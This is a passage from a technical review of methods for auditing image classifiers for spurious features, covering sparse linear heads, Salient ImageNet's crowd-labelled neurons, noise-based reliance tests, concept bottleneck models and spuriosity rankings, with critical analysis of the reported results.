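Wong and colleagues measured how much of a model's accuracy depends on a few features. They tested each head using only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, then using only the remaining features. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Head | All features | Top ten | Without the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dense | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 |
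| Standard | Sparse | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Robust | Dense | 61.23 | 28.99 | 34.65 |
| Robust | Sparse | 59.99 | 45.82 | 19.83 |

Making the head sparse lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points in either model. In the standard model's dense head, the top ten features alone reach more than 55% accuracy, and so do the other 2,038 alone. An auditor could therefore understand the top ten fully and still know little about a large part of what the head can do. The sparse head is far less redundant, as its accuracy drops to 10.84% without the top ten.

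Ten features retain 97% of the sparse head's accuracy in the standard model but only 76% in the robust one, partly because the robust head uses more features. The robust head in the human studies, which was slightly less accurate than the one in the table, used an average of 39 features per class, about twice as many as the standard model needs.

Wong and colleagues don't explain why the robust model needs more features. A plausible reason is that the faint patterns that adversarial training weakens are specific to one class, while many classes share the coarser patterns that remain. The head would then have to combine more of these to distinguish one class from 999 others. The results for Places-10, a set of photographs of scenes in only ten classes, fit this explanation. The robust model's sparse head reached 76.60% accuracy with ten features per class, compared with 77.80% when all features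 were used.

Each robust feature is easier to interpret, but an auditor of ImageNet classes has to examine more of them to account for the same share of the model's accuracy, which offsets some of their advantage.

### Which network each study used

Wong and colleagues ran three studies with crowd workers and a test with edited photographs to find out whether sparse heads help people. They did not use the same network throughout, and which network they used determines whether a result is evidence about robust features. These details are mostly in the appendices.

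| Study | Network | What participants saw | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's choice | Robust | Feature visualisations and weights | Dense and sparse head |
| Naming shared patterns | Standard | Photographs with class labels | Dense and sparse head |
| Edited photographs | Standard, the source of the patterns | No participants | Before and after the edit |
| Explaining misclassifications | Robust | A photograph and two feature visualisations | Responsible and random feature |

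No study compares a robust network with a standard one on the same task, so none isolates the effect of robustness. The first two isolate the effect of sparsity.

Wong and colleagues used visualisations of robust models in the main text because they consider those of standard models hard to interpret.

### Predicting the model's choice

In the first study, participants saw five features that the model uses for a class, with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then had to choose which of three photographs the model would give the highest probability of belonging to that class. Had they known the name, they could have picked the photograph of an aeroplane for "airliner" without looking at the features. Five people worked on each of the 2,000 tasks, which covered 100 classes and both heads.

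Participants chose correctly in 63.0% of tasks with the sparse head and 35.6% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.3%. In some tasks, the photograph with the highest score did not show the hidden class. Participants still chose it 57.3% of the time with the sparse head, compared with 30.6% with the dense one, so they were doing more than recognising the class from its visualised features.

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work in the Alignment Newsletter, praised the design for keeping participants' prior knowledge out of the results. But he called the scores a first step, because he thought people who understood the model should get 95% or more. That score would be hard to reach with this design, because participants saw only five randomly chosen features out of an average of 39 and so lacked much of the relevant information. Five features also account for less of a dense head's decision,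 since it spreads its evidence over many more features, and this partly explains the gain of 27 percentage points from sparsity. Both heads used the same robust features, so the gain isn't evidence that robustness helps.

### Naming shared patterns and adding them to photographs

The second study looked for spurious features directly. For each head of the standard network, Wong and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of classes that share an important neural feature. Participants saw the three photographs from each class that activated the feature most, for example three of marimbas and three of ice lollies. They said whether all six shared a prominent pattern, described it, and decided for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. The researchers included a second class to rule out patterns that all photographs of one class share but that don't activate the feature.

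Participants found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse head. They judged a smaller fraction of these patterns to be spurious than with the dense head. This may be because the fitting procedure favours features of the object itself, or because the dense head uses spurious cues through features that the sparse head drops. In the second case, an audit of the sparse head would understate the original model's reliance on spurious cues. The study's results can't distinguish between these explanations, and there was no answer key for checking whether participants had named the right pattern.

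For some patterns, the researchers also tested whether the model uses them. They took photographs of other classes, marked a region by hand and blended in a background from the web. The model with the sparse head then predicted "ballplayer" when the background was a chain-link fence and "snorkel" when it was water. Barlow's purse rule was not tested with this kind of intervention. Wong and colleagues write that such edits consistently changed the sparse head's prediction and sometimes the dense head's too, but they give no counts. The new background also covers part of the old one, which may have been evidence for the original class. A control with an unrelated background, such as sand, would separate the effect of adding the pattern from the effect of covering the old background.

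In their experiments with text, the researchers did measure how well findings carry over to the original head. They examined a toxic-comment classifier trained not to treat the names of religious and other groups as signs of toxicity. The sparse head's features indicated that the classifier now treated such words as evidence against toxicity. When the researchers added the word "christianity" to toxic comments, the model with the sparse head reclassified 74.4% of them as harmless, and the original model 62.2%. The sparse head had revealed a real fault in the original model but exaggerated its size.

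### Tracing a misclassification to one feature

The third study concerned errors of the robust network with a sparse head. For an image $x$ of class $l$ that the model wrongly assigns to class $p$, the score

$$\gamma_j = (w_{pj}-w_{lj})\,R_j(x)$$

measures how much feature $j$ favours the wrong class over the right one. Wong and colleagues took the feature with the highest score and set it to zero. In 5,673 cases, this alone restored the correct label. They put the share of errors at 26% in the appendix and at over 30% in the main text. The model's accuracy of 57.65% on 50,000 test images implies about 21,200 errors, which agrees better with the lower figure.

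They then tested whether people could see the pattern that had misled the model. Participants saw one of these photographs and visualisations of two features, without being told either class. One feature was the one that most favoured the correct class, and the other was either the feature responsible for the error or one chosen at random. Participants judged the responsible feature to be present in the photograph 70.7% of the time, and the random feature 16.6%. In 60.1% of cases, they considered the responsible feature a better match for the photograph than the feature for the correct class. In one example, red tips in a photograph led the model to predict "maracas", and an engineer could respond by adding images of maracas without red tips to the training set.

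The result shows that people can often recognise a pattern in a photograph from the visualisation of a robust feature. But the comparison with a random feature is easy, because most of the 2,048 features are unrelated to a given photograph. A harder test would use another feature that is typical of the wrong class but did not cause the error.

Sparse heads can also help explain why a model confuses two classes. Wong and colleagues found that the more features two classes share in the sparse head, the more often the model mistakes one for the other. For example, the robust model often confuses "pier" with "suspension bridge", and an auditor can look at which features the two classes share.

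### Two objections

Singla and Feizi write that the method cannot analyse the failures of standard models. They also object that participants had to find a common pattern in several photographs without any indication of where to look.

The first objection is too broad. The elastic net works with any network that ends in a linear layer, and both the study of shared patterns and the edited photographs concern a standard network. The objection does apply to the misclassification study, which used a robust network because it needs readable visualisations. The method also has a limitation that Singla and Feizi don't mention. Even with a standard network, it analyses a new head, and its findings may not hold for the old one.

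The second objection is correct for the study of shared patterns, because adding a second class removes only some of the ambiguity. Photographs of otters and ducks, for instance, could have water, reeds and the colour brown in common, and a participant might name the reeds when the neuron responds to water. Wong and colleagues used LIME, a feature attribution method, to mark the image regions that activate a neuron. Showing participants these marks could have remedied the problem, but they saw the photographs without them.

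### Heads with fewer features

Later methods made heads sparser by no longer keeping the features fixed. *Take 5* (2023) uses glm-saga on a selection of more diverse features, then fine-tunes the features to suit the sparse head. *QPM* (2025) selects features and assigns them to classes in a single optimisation problem, which favours features that match their classes and avoids selecting similar ones. It then fine-tunes the features too. All weights in its head are 0 or 1, and a class typically has at most five features. *MonoQPM* (2026) reports that allowing more features per class brought no significant gain in accuracy on the real-world datasets used to evaluate the method. *CHiQPM* (2025) reports that a QPM based on ResNet-34 reached 83.0% and 91.3% accuracy on two datasets with 50 features in total.

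An auditor can read such a head in minutes. But fine-tuning changes what the neurons respond to, so the result is a new classifier. This suits a team that plans to deploy the readable model, but the method of Wong and colleagues, which keeps the features fixed, is better for finding out what an existing classifier relies on.

### Heads on named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, the network scores a list of named concepts, such as "hooked beak", and a linear head computes the class from these scores. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) builds one from a standard ResNet-50. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks the network's features into simpler ones, supplies the candidate concepts. GPT-4.1, which processes both images and text, names each concept from photographs that do and don't activate it. For each concept, GPT-4.1 then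 labels up to about 1,000 photographs by whether they contain it. A new layer learns to predict these labels, and glm-saga fits a sparse linear head on top of this layer.

On ImageNet, this model has 2,648 concepts and an accuracy of 72.18%, compared with 76.15% for the original network. On average, five concepts account for at least 95% of the contributions to a class score. This figure counts the concepts that matter for one image, while the 20 features of Wong and colleagues are all the nonzero weights for a class, so the two aren't comparable. Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly 420 dollars in total. The names replace the readable visualisations of the robust network, and the method involves no adversarial training.

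A name can still mislead, because a concept score may carry information unrelated to its name. To test this, De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words on a dataset of bird species. The random words gave about the same accuracy as the real concepts when a prediction used ten or more concepts. The real concepts did better when it used three to five, so sparsity reduces the problem but does not remove it.

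They also concede that there is no systematic way to check whether the network has learned a concept as intended or recognises it by a spurious cue. For example, a head might rely on "webbed feet" while the layer below detects webbed feet by the water around them, and an auditor who looked only at the head would approve of it.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) scores concepts separately for different regions of an image. One of its tests uses Waterbirds, a dataset in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model does worst, was 72.00%, up from 65.11% for the best earlier concept model tested. Two training methods designed to handle this kind of spurious correlation reached 86.0% and 92.9%, but they don't explain their predictions.

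### Removing the spurious concepts

Finding a spurious concept is useful only if an engineer can act on it, and the obvious step is to delete it from the head. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had six people mark the spurious concepts in two kinds of model. In PIP-Net the concepts are recurring image patches, and in Post-hoc CBM they are words that CLIP matches to the image. Their test datasets included Waterbirds and MetaShift, which both have known spurious correlations. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

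| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Concepts removed | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removed, then retrained | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Removal helped PIP-Net a little and made Post-hoc CBM worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that vocabulary size explains the difference. PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts, so many remain after removal, whereas Post-hoc CBM has only 10 to 30 and had relied on the background instead of the useful ones. After ordinary retraining, the models often relied on the background again through different concepts. For example, the original Post-hoc CBM used "beach", "harbor" and "lake" as evidence for waterbirds, and the retrained one used "water".

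The paper's own method, CBDebug, uses the marked concepts to change the training data. It gives more weight to images that go against the spurious correlation, such as a waterbird on grass, and mixes spurious patterns into images that follow it. CBDebug gave the best result of the four in every column, although the 51.9% figure has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across sessions.

CBDebug treats a concept as spurious for the whole task or not at all. That works when the only classes are waterbirds and landbirds, but not for ImageNet, where flowers are spurious for only some classes. In a sparse head, an engineer can set a single weight to zero to remove flowers for "monarch butterfly" while keeping them for "daisy". The Post-hoc CBM results suggest that this edit may not be enough, because the other features may still carry the same cue, or may be too weak for the model to recognise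 a butterfly without it.

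## Salient ImageNet: labelling neurons as core or spurious

Flowers are a spurious feature for "monarch butterfly" but a core feature for "daisy", so an engineer who wants to remove spurious features has to know which ones are spurious for each class. Singla and Feizi had crowd workers judge this for the neurons of a robust ResNet-50. They then used the neurons' heatmaps to mark each feature in dozens of photographs, which form a dataset called Salient ImageNet. To test whether standard classifiers rely on these features, they added noise to the marked regions.

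### Choosing neurons without using errors

The workers could judge only a small share of the two million class-feature pairs. Barlow's selection by failure overlooks cues that always lead to the right answer, so Singla and Feizi select the neurons that contribute most to the class score. For a class $c$, they take the set $P_c$ of training images that the robust model assigns to the class. They average each neuron's activation over these images and multiply the average by the neuron's weight in the linear head:

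$$\mathrm{IV}_{cj}=w_{cj}\cdot\frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{x\in P_c}R_j(x)$$

They call this the neural feature importance of feature $j$ for class $c$. Because the head is a weighted sum, the importances of all 2,048 neurons and the constant $b_c$ add up to the average logit for the class on these images. A water neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 for "otter" has an importance of 1, even if the model makes no errors on otters.

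The score describes the robust model, and an audited model may give the same cue more or less weight. The score also leaves out competing classes. A water neuron that adds 1 to the logits of both "otter" and "beaver" is important for both classes but doesn't help the model tell them apart.

Singla and Feizi kept the five neurons with the highest importance for each class.

### The crowd task

Each task paired one class with one neuron. The left panel showed the five photographs that activated the neuron most, chosen from those the robust model had assigned to the class, along with their heatmaps and feature attacks. The right panel gave the class's name, a broader category, a definition, Wikipedia links and three example photographs. Workers decided whether the highlighted pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence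 from 1 to 5.

Five workers answered each task. A feature counts as spurious if at least three of them chose "separate object" or "background", and as core if at least three chose "main object". A three-to-two vote therefore produces the same label as a unanimous one. Workers earned ten cents per task and about eight dollars an hour, which implies they spent about 45 seconds on each task.

Workers' answers depended on how the question defined "spurious". In an early version, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the object's label. Workers marked limbs as spurious for "dog", because a dog is still recognisable when its limbs are out of view. In the final version, workers judged whether the pattern was part of the object, so limbs counted as core. By this rule, a purse's buckle would probably be core too, although many purses have none.

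Singla and Feizi also formally define a spurious feature as one that is independent of the label once the core features are known. If a photograph clearly shows an otter's fur and face, the water adds no information about the label. They concede that the definition is incomplete because it ignores other confounding factors.

The rule is harder to apply to classes that are places. Workers judged one feature to be spurious for "sandbar", and adding noise to its region reduced a standard model's accuracy by 60 percentage points. But a sandbar is partly defined by its surroundings, so a large drop in accuracy is not clearly a fault in the model.

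In explaining their labels, workers used the word "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", which referred to the feature attacks, only 29 times. They were instructed to turn to the feature attack only when the heatmap was unclear, so the counts don't show that the attacks were unhelpful. The counts do suggest that most labels came from photographs and heatmaps, which an auditor can also produce from a standard ResNet-50. The neurons of a robust model may still respond to more coherent patterns, but Singla and Feizi did not repeat the task with a standard model's neurons, so their study doesn't show how much better the robust labels are.

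### From five photographs to 65

The workers saw only five photographs per neuron, too few to test a classifier. For each class-feature pair, Singla and Feizi therefore took the class's 65 training photographs that activated the neuron most, 5% of the usual 1,300. They used the grid of values behind each heatmap as a soft mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. One label for a neuron thus yields 65 photographs with the cue marked.

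This works only if the neuron responds to the same thing in all 65 photographs. To check, Singla and Feizi showed workers the five with the highest activations and the five with the lowest, all with heatmaps. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers said the heatmaps in both groups focused on the same pattern.

This tests consistency, but the workers didn't judge again whether the pattern was spurious, so a neuron with the wrong label could pass. The check also doesn't address a weakness in the masks. The program rescales each mask separately so that its brightest point is always 1, even in a photograph where the neuron barely responds. A mask therefore shows where the neuron responds most, but not how strongly.

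### How many features are spurious

Singla and Feizi began with 232 classes. To choose them, they ranked the ImageNet classes by the accuracy of a standard and a robust ResNet-50, with images grouped by label and by prediction, and took the top 50 and bottom 50 of each ranking. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, repeated the labelling procedure for the other 768 classes.

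| | First 232 classes | Other 768 classes | All 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-feature pairs | 1,160 | 3,840 | 5,000 |
| Pairs judged spurious | 160 (14%) | 468 (12%) | 630 (13%) |
| Classes with a spurious feature | 93 (40%) | 264 (34%) | 357 (36%) |

The 264 is the difference between the two published class counts. The published total of 630 pairs is two more than the two studies' combined count, which is too small a difference to matter. The classes at the extremes had slightly more spurious features than the rest, but the other classes clearly have them too.

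All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt" in the first study, and for 15 classes in the full set. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) collected object outlines for these 15 classes, which don't depend on any neuron's heatmap. They found that models relied on spurious features far more in these classes than in RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. The objects also tended to be smaller and further from the centre, which they consider a cause of the greater reliance. So the crowd labels had picked out classes that really were unusual.

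The extended dataset used a stricter check of its masks. Workers looked at 15 photographs drawn from the 260 with the highest activations, and also had to say whether any heatmap differed from the others. The masks passed for 96.5% of core pairs but only 86.8% of spurious ones, so about one spurious pair in eight has masks that don't reliably mark a single pattern.

The University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* page gives a total of 6,405,835 masks, five for each of the 1,281,167 photographs. The check covered only the 260 strongest photographs for each pair, about a fifth of the masks. Singla and colleagues warn that the other masks may be of lower quality.

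### Adding noise to the cue

A label describes what a neuron in the robust model responds to. To find out whether an audited model uses the same cue, Singla and Feizi damage the cue in the photographs and measure the audited model's accuracy again. They replace an image $x$ with

$$x' = x+\sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

Here $z$ is random noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with one value for each colour value of each pixel. The mask $m$ scales the noise pixel by pixel ($\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry), and $\sigma$ sets the overall strength of the noise. With $\sigma=0.25$, the usual value in the tests, the noise typically changes a colour value by a quarter of the range from black to white where the mask is 1, and changes nothing where the mask is 0.

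Salient ImageNet adds mild noise to the region rather than painting it black. Classifiers don't see photographs with black patches in training, so a black patch could reduce accuracy simply because it is unfamiliar. Mild noise leaves the content recognisable to a person, which also limits the harm when a mask is slightly off target.

Noise on fingers lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy for "band aid" by 41.5 points. Noise on food lowered its accuracy for "plate" by 32.3 points, and noise on flowers lowered its accuracy for a species of butterfly by 21.5 points. Each figure comes from 65 photographs, so one photograph changes the accuracy by about 1.5 points.

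Neuron 925 in the robust model probably responds to water. Workers judged it spurious for several animals that live in or near water, but the standard model's losses under noise varied widely from one animal to another.

| Class | Training accuracy (%) | Points lost with noise on neuron 925's region |
|---|---|---|
| Drake | 95.5 | 41.5 |
| Hippopotamus | 97.8 | 27.7 |
| Black swan | 98.8 | 4.6 |
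| American coot | 97.5 | 3.1 |
| Red-breasted merganser | 97.2 | 3.1 |

For the merganser, this neuron has the highest importance of all, but adding noise to its region changed the standard model's prediction on only about two of 65 photographs. An engineer who relied only on the crowd label and the importance score would have reported a fault that this test barely detects. Barlow and the sparse heads also leave a gap between the features an auditor reads and the model under audit, and the noise test is a practical way to narrow it.

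Singla and colleagues also used the test to compare several models, including ResNet-50 and a CLIP model. Adding noise to a spurious feature of "hamper" lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 56.9 points and CLIP's by 7.7. For a spurious feature of "padlock", ResNet-50 lost 12.3 points and CLIP lost 63.1. If one model simply tolerated noise better, it should have lost less in both cases. The reversal suggests that the two models rely on different cues.

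### The drake

In Singla and Feizi's most striking example, the standard ResNet-50 correctly classifies 95.4% of the training photographs of the class "drake" (a male duck). Workers labelled three of the class's five features as core, including one for the bird's head, and two as spurious, including one for water. Adding noise with $\sigma=0.25$ to either spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, compared with at most 4.6 points for any core feature.

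Singla and Feizi saw that this comparison might be unfair. The masks for water tend to be larger than those for a head, so the same $\sigma$ adds more total noise to the water. They therefore raised $\sigma$ for the core features until the average Euclidean length of the noise was at least close to that for the spurious features.

| Neuron | Label | Points lost at σ = 0.25 | Length of noise | Points lost at matched size | Length of noise |
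|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1113 | Core | 1.5 | 36.6 | 16.9 | 60.4 |
| 1339 | Core | 4.6 | 32.9 | 16.9 | 54.7 |
| 736 | Core | 0.0 | 28.9 | 7.7 | 55.6 |
| 925 | Spurious | 41.5 | 47.5 | 41.5 | 47.5 |
| 341 | Spurious | 46.2 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 55.2 |

Noise on the core features now causes a drop of up to 16.9 points, so the gap shrinks by about a third. The gap is still large, so the standard model evidently depends on a drake's surroundings.

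Of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, 34 had one whose loss was at least 20 points larger than that of some core feature. This criterion is lenient because it compares the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging core feature. Singla and Feizi don't say how many classes meet the reverse criterion.

Salient ImageNet gives details for 15 of the 34 classes and reports similar trends once the noise is matched, but its figures only partly support this. Noise on the spurious feature still lowers accuracy more in 11 of the 15 classes, but the gap is 20 points or more in only seven. For "house finch", the order reverses. At $\sigma=0.25$, accuracy fell 3.1 points with noise on the core feature and 24.6 with noise on the spurious feature, but at matched size, noise on the core feature lowered it by 60 points. Noise on the core feature also lowers accuracy clearly more for "coucal"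 and "jacamar", and the two effects are nearly equal for "bulbul".

However, matching can overcorrect. Noise in a small region has to be stronger at each pixel to reach the same total length, and for the "brambling" $\sigma$ rose to 0.6. Noise this strong may make the bird's head unrecognisable, while the background noise leaves the bird easy to identify. Neither comparison is neutral, so the most credible cases are those with a much larger spurious loss in both, such as "drake", "ringlet" and "wok".

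### Core and spurious accuracy

To compare whole models, Singla and Feizi combined the features of each class. Let $D_c$ be the set of photographs of class $c$ that have at least one spurious mask. If a photograph has several, the combined mask $s_x$ takes the largest value at each pixel. The core accuracy for the class is then

$$\mathrm{acc}^{(C)}_c=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\mathbb{1}\big[h\big(x+\sigma(z\odot s_x)\big)=c\big]$$

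where $h$ gives the model's predicted class, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Core accuracy is thus the accuracy that remains when there is noise on the spurious regions and the model has to rely on core features. Spurious accuracy is the reverse, with noise on the core regions of photographs that have core masks. The figures for a whole model are averages over classes. A model that recognises objects by their own features should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

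Singla and Feizi measured how much accuracy four standard models lost when noise was added to the core or spurious regions of images: ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7. At every noise level, each model lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. They concluded that the models don't distinguish between the two when predicting a class. They consider this unsurprising, since ordinary training doesn't teach models to make the distinction.

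Classes with the same accuracy on unaltered photographs could differ greatly in accuracy once noise was added to their spurious regions. Without noise, the model correctly classified every "triumphal arch" and every "ostrich" in this test. With very strong noise on the spurious regions ($\sigma=2$), it still classified about 40% of the arches correctly, but almost none of the ostriches.

### Does a loss of accuracy prove reliance?

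The inference from these losses depends on the noise damaging the marked cue and little else. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the masks may not cover a cue completely. The masks can also cover too much, because the heatmaps are coarse. In one example from Singla and colleagues, a spurious mask centres on the background but extends over much of the object. Noise in that region would reduce the accuracy of even a classifier that ignored the background.

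Noise can also do more than remove evidence. For the monkey class "titi", noise on a core feature raised the standard model's accuracy by 12.3 points at matched size. A useful control would add noise of the same strength and extent to a part of the photograph that contains neither the object nor the cue. Another option is to collect images that contain the cue without the object instead of adding noise, as *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, 2023) did with photographs from the web.

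Singla and colleagues raised several objections to the original averages. In the extended dataset, 985 classes have a core feature but only 357 have a spurious one, so core and spurious accuracy are measured on different sets of photographs. The spurious masks are less reliable than the core masks and can overlap with them. A model that tolerates noise well will also lose little accuracy from noise in either region, whichever features it relies on.

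They therefore used only photographs with a core mask, enlarged that mask by 30 pixels in every direction, and treated everything outside it as spurious. ResNet-50 then lost 34.6 points of accuracy from noise on the core region and 7.8 from noise elsewhere. Wide ResNet-50 lost 11.7 points from noise on the core region, and EfficientNet-B4 lost 4.9, while noise elsewhere slightly raised the accuracy of both. With these masks, the losses were no longer equal, as they had been in the earlier finding. They then compared 42 models in this way, including adversarially trained ones.

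The revised measurement is tidier, but it is biased in the models' favour. An enlarged mask includes the background next to the object, so the water touching a duck now counts as core. The measurement also uses the photographs that activate core features most strongly, in which a classifier least needs other evidence. The results for individual classes remain the better guide for an auditor, because a classifier can rely mostly on core features on average and still depend on water to recognise drakes.

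Both versions of the test also use photographs from ImageNet's training set, which the four standard models were trained on. The losses could be larger or smaller on new photographs.

Singla and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't involve noise, although it concerns the robust model. For 324 classes with both core and spurious features, they compared the images that the model wrongly assigned to a class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features. For example, the model labelled a fireboat an "airship", apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features helped to separate true members of the class from other images. So spurious features cause errors more often than they prevent them, at least in this model.

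### Cues without a label

Inspecting only five neurons per class may miss spurious features. Singla and Feizi found at least 19 spurious features at every rank of importance from first to fifth, and more at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the first three. There is no reason to expect the sixth neuron to be free of them, so 160 is a lower bound on the number of spurious features in the 232 classes. Singla and Feizi suggest inspecting more than five neurons for a thorough audit and acknowledge that core accuracy is incomplete for this reason. A class without a spurious label may have spurious cues in lower-ranked neurons. A cue can also be spread over several neurons, none of which shows it clearly.

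If a pattern that only the standard model uses lies in a marked region, the noise might damage it too, and the auditor would then blame the wrong cue.

Singla and Feizi also concede that their method does not handle cues without a location, such as gender or race. For example, a mask for an overall colour cast would have to cover the whole photograph, so the noise would also damage the object.

### Training with the masks

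The masks can also help to repair a classifier. Singla and colleagues trained new ResNet-50 models with noise on everything outside the core mask. They added the noise to a random half of the batches, because models that saw noise in every batch adapted to it and did worse on clean photographs. They also penalised the model when its loss was sensitive to pixels outside the core mask. This approach doesn't require anyone to identify the spurious cues, since any cue outside the core region receives noise.

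With both changes, core accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and accuracy on clean photographs changed little, from 74.4% to 75.0%. Some of the improvement may only be tolerance of noise, because the training and the test used the same kind of noise. Tolerance alone should also have raised spurious accuracy, which is measured with noise on the object, but spurious accuracy fell from 12.1% to 9.0%. That is encouraging, though the drop is small compared with the variation between the four training runs. Tests with other changes to the background, such as a new setting, would be more convincing.

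Singla and colleagues recommend deciding class by class whether to suppress a spurious cue, because removing every one isn't always desirable. They mention a photograph in which most of the matchstick is outside the frame, and the model recognises it by the flame. Under the formal definition, a spurious feature is redundant only when the core features are known, and here the core features are hardly visible.

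## Spuriosity rankings: sorting a dataset by its spurious cues

An engineer deciding whether to suppress a cue for a given class needs to know how much worse a classifier does without it. Salient ImageNet estimated this by adding noise to the cue, but its coarse masks made the drops in accuracy hard to interpret. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues instead sort a class's unaltered images by the strength of the class's spurious cues and compare a classifier's accuracy at the two ends of the list.

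### The score for two otters

The sorting uses the 5,000 class-feature pairs that crowd workers labelled for Salient ImageNet. Let $S_c$ be the set of neural features that the workers judged spurious for class $c$. The spuriosity of an image $x$ of that class is

$$s_c(x)=\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{j\in S_c}\frac{R_j(x)-\mu_{cj}}{\sigma_{cj}}$$

Here $\mu_{cj}$ and $\sigma_{cj}$ are the mean and standard deviation of neural feature $j$ over the images of class $c$. The score therefore measures each activation in standard deviations above or below the class mean. Without this normalization, a neuron with typically large activations would dominate the score.

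Suppose "otter" has two spurious features, water and rocks. The activations below are invented.

| | Class mean | Standard deviation | Otter swimming | Standardised | Otter on a lawn | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −1.5 |
| Rocks | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Spuriosity | | | | 1.15 | | −0.95 |

An image of a swimming otter ranks near the top, and one of an otter on a lawn ranks near the bottom. The score doesn't depend on the model being audited, so the same ranking can be used for any number of classifiers.

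Spuriosity weights every spurious feature equally, whether or not a classifier uses it. A photograph with water at 1.5 and rocks at −1.5 has a spuriosity of 0, the same as one where both are average. A classifier that relies on water alone would treat the two very differently.

### Low-ranked images as natural counterexamples

Most otter photographs may contain water, but among 1,300 there are usually some that don't. A classifier that has learned to associate otters with water should do worse on these. Sorting by the water cue puts them at the bottom of the list, and because they are real photographs, artificial noise can't explain a wrong prediction.

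However, the ranking is only relative. If every otter in the dataset is in water, the lowest-ranked photograph still shows water, though perhaps less of it. *Spuriosity Rankings for Free* (Azizmalayeri, Abbasi and colleagues, 2023) warns that a subset chosen for having few spurious cues may still contain some.

Low-ranked photographs can also be hard for other reasons. Otters on land may be further from the camera or partly hidden by grass, much as the cups without a dining table tended to be smaller. Lower accuracy at the bottom of the list is therefore consistent with the model relying on water but doesn't prove it. An engineer could compare photographs from the two ends in which the animals are a similar size.

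Azizmalayeri and colleagues replace the labelled neurons with an object detector that can look for any object by name. They rank each photograph by how confidently the detector finds the object, and treat low confidence as high spuriosity. They use no human labels and report results similar to those of Moayeri and colleagues. But their score measures how visible the object is rather than whether a spurious cue is present. An otter in full view on a lake would rank low in spuriosity despite the water, while one hidden in a hedge would rank high.

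*SpurLens* (2025), which extends the approach to language models that accept images, uses detectors to look for the cue itself. For 20 randomly chosen pairs of object and cue, human annotators marked whether the cue was present. The accuracy gaps computed from their marks correlated at 0.988 with those from the detector. A detector can thus rank images reliably once someone has named the cue. The robust neurons are useful earlier, when nobody yet knows which cue to look for.

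### The spurious gap across 89 models

The spurious gap for a class is the difference in accuracy between the two ends of its ranking:

$$\mathrm{gap}_c=\mathrm{acc}(T_c)-\mathrm{acc}(B_c)$$

$T_c$ contains the ten validation images of class $c$ with the highest spuriosity, and $B_c$ contains the ten with the lowest. If a classifier recognises nine of the ten most spurious otter photographs and six of the ten least spurious, the accuracy gap is 30 percentage points.

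Moayeri and colleagues computed the gap for 89 models on the 357 ImageNet classes with a spurious feature. Accuracy was 10 to 30% lower on the images with weak cues, depending on the model, and even the best models showed a drop. The gap's variance across classes was 3.1 times its variance across models.

The models also tended to have large gaps for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Moayeri and colleagues call this figure $r$ in the main text and $r^2$ in an appendix, so one model's gaps account for either about 48% of the variance in another's (if it is $r$) or 69% (if it is $r^2$). The gaps of CLIP, which was used without training on ImageNet labels, agreed least with those of the other models.

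Twenty photographs are too few to measure the accuracy gap for one class precisely. If a classifier is right 80% of the time at both ends of the ranking, chance alone gives the measured gap a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Averaging the gap over 357 classes reduces the error to about one point, so the average is well measured.

Chance may also raise the correlation between models, because Moayeri and colleagues tested every model on the same 20 photographs per class. If all the models misclassify one of the ten low-ranked photographs because it is blurred, the gap for that class rises by 10 points in every model. This shared rise is little evidence that the models use the cue. A cleaner test would split the photographs at each end of the ranking in half, measure one model on the first half and another on the second, and correlate the gaps.

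*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) provides independent evidence that spurious cues recur across models. It looks for cues in the weights of a classifier trained on fixed features. The cues it found also affected other networks, and lowered accuracy on the tested ImageNet classes by up to 95%. This test is an intervention rather than a comparison of existing photographs, so it doesn't share the problem of the 20 images.

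### Do the data matter more than the training method?

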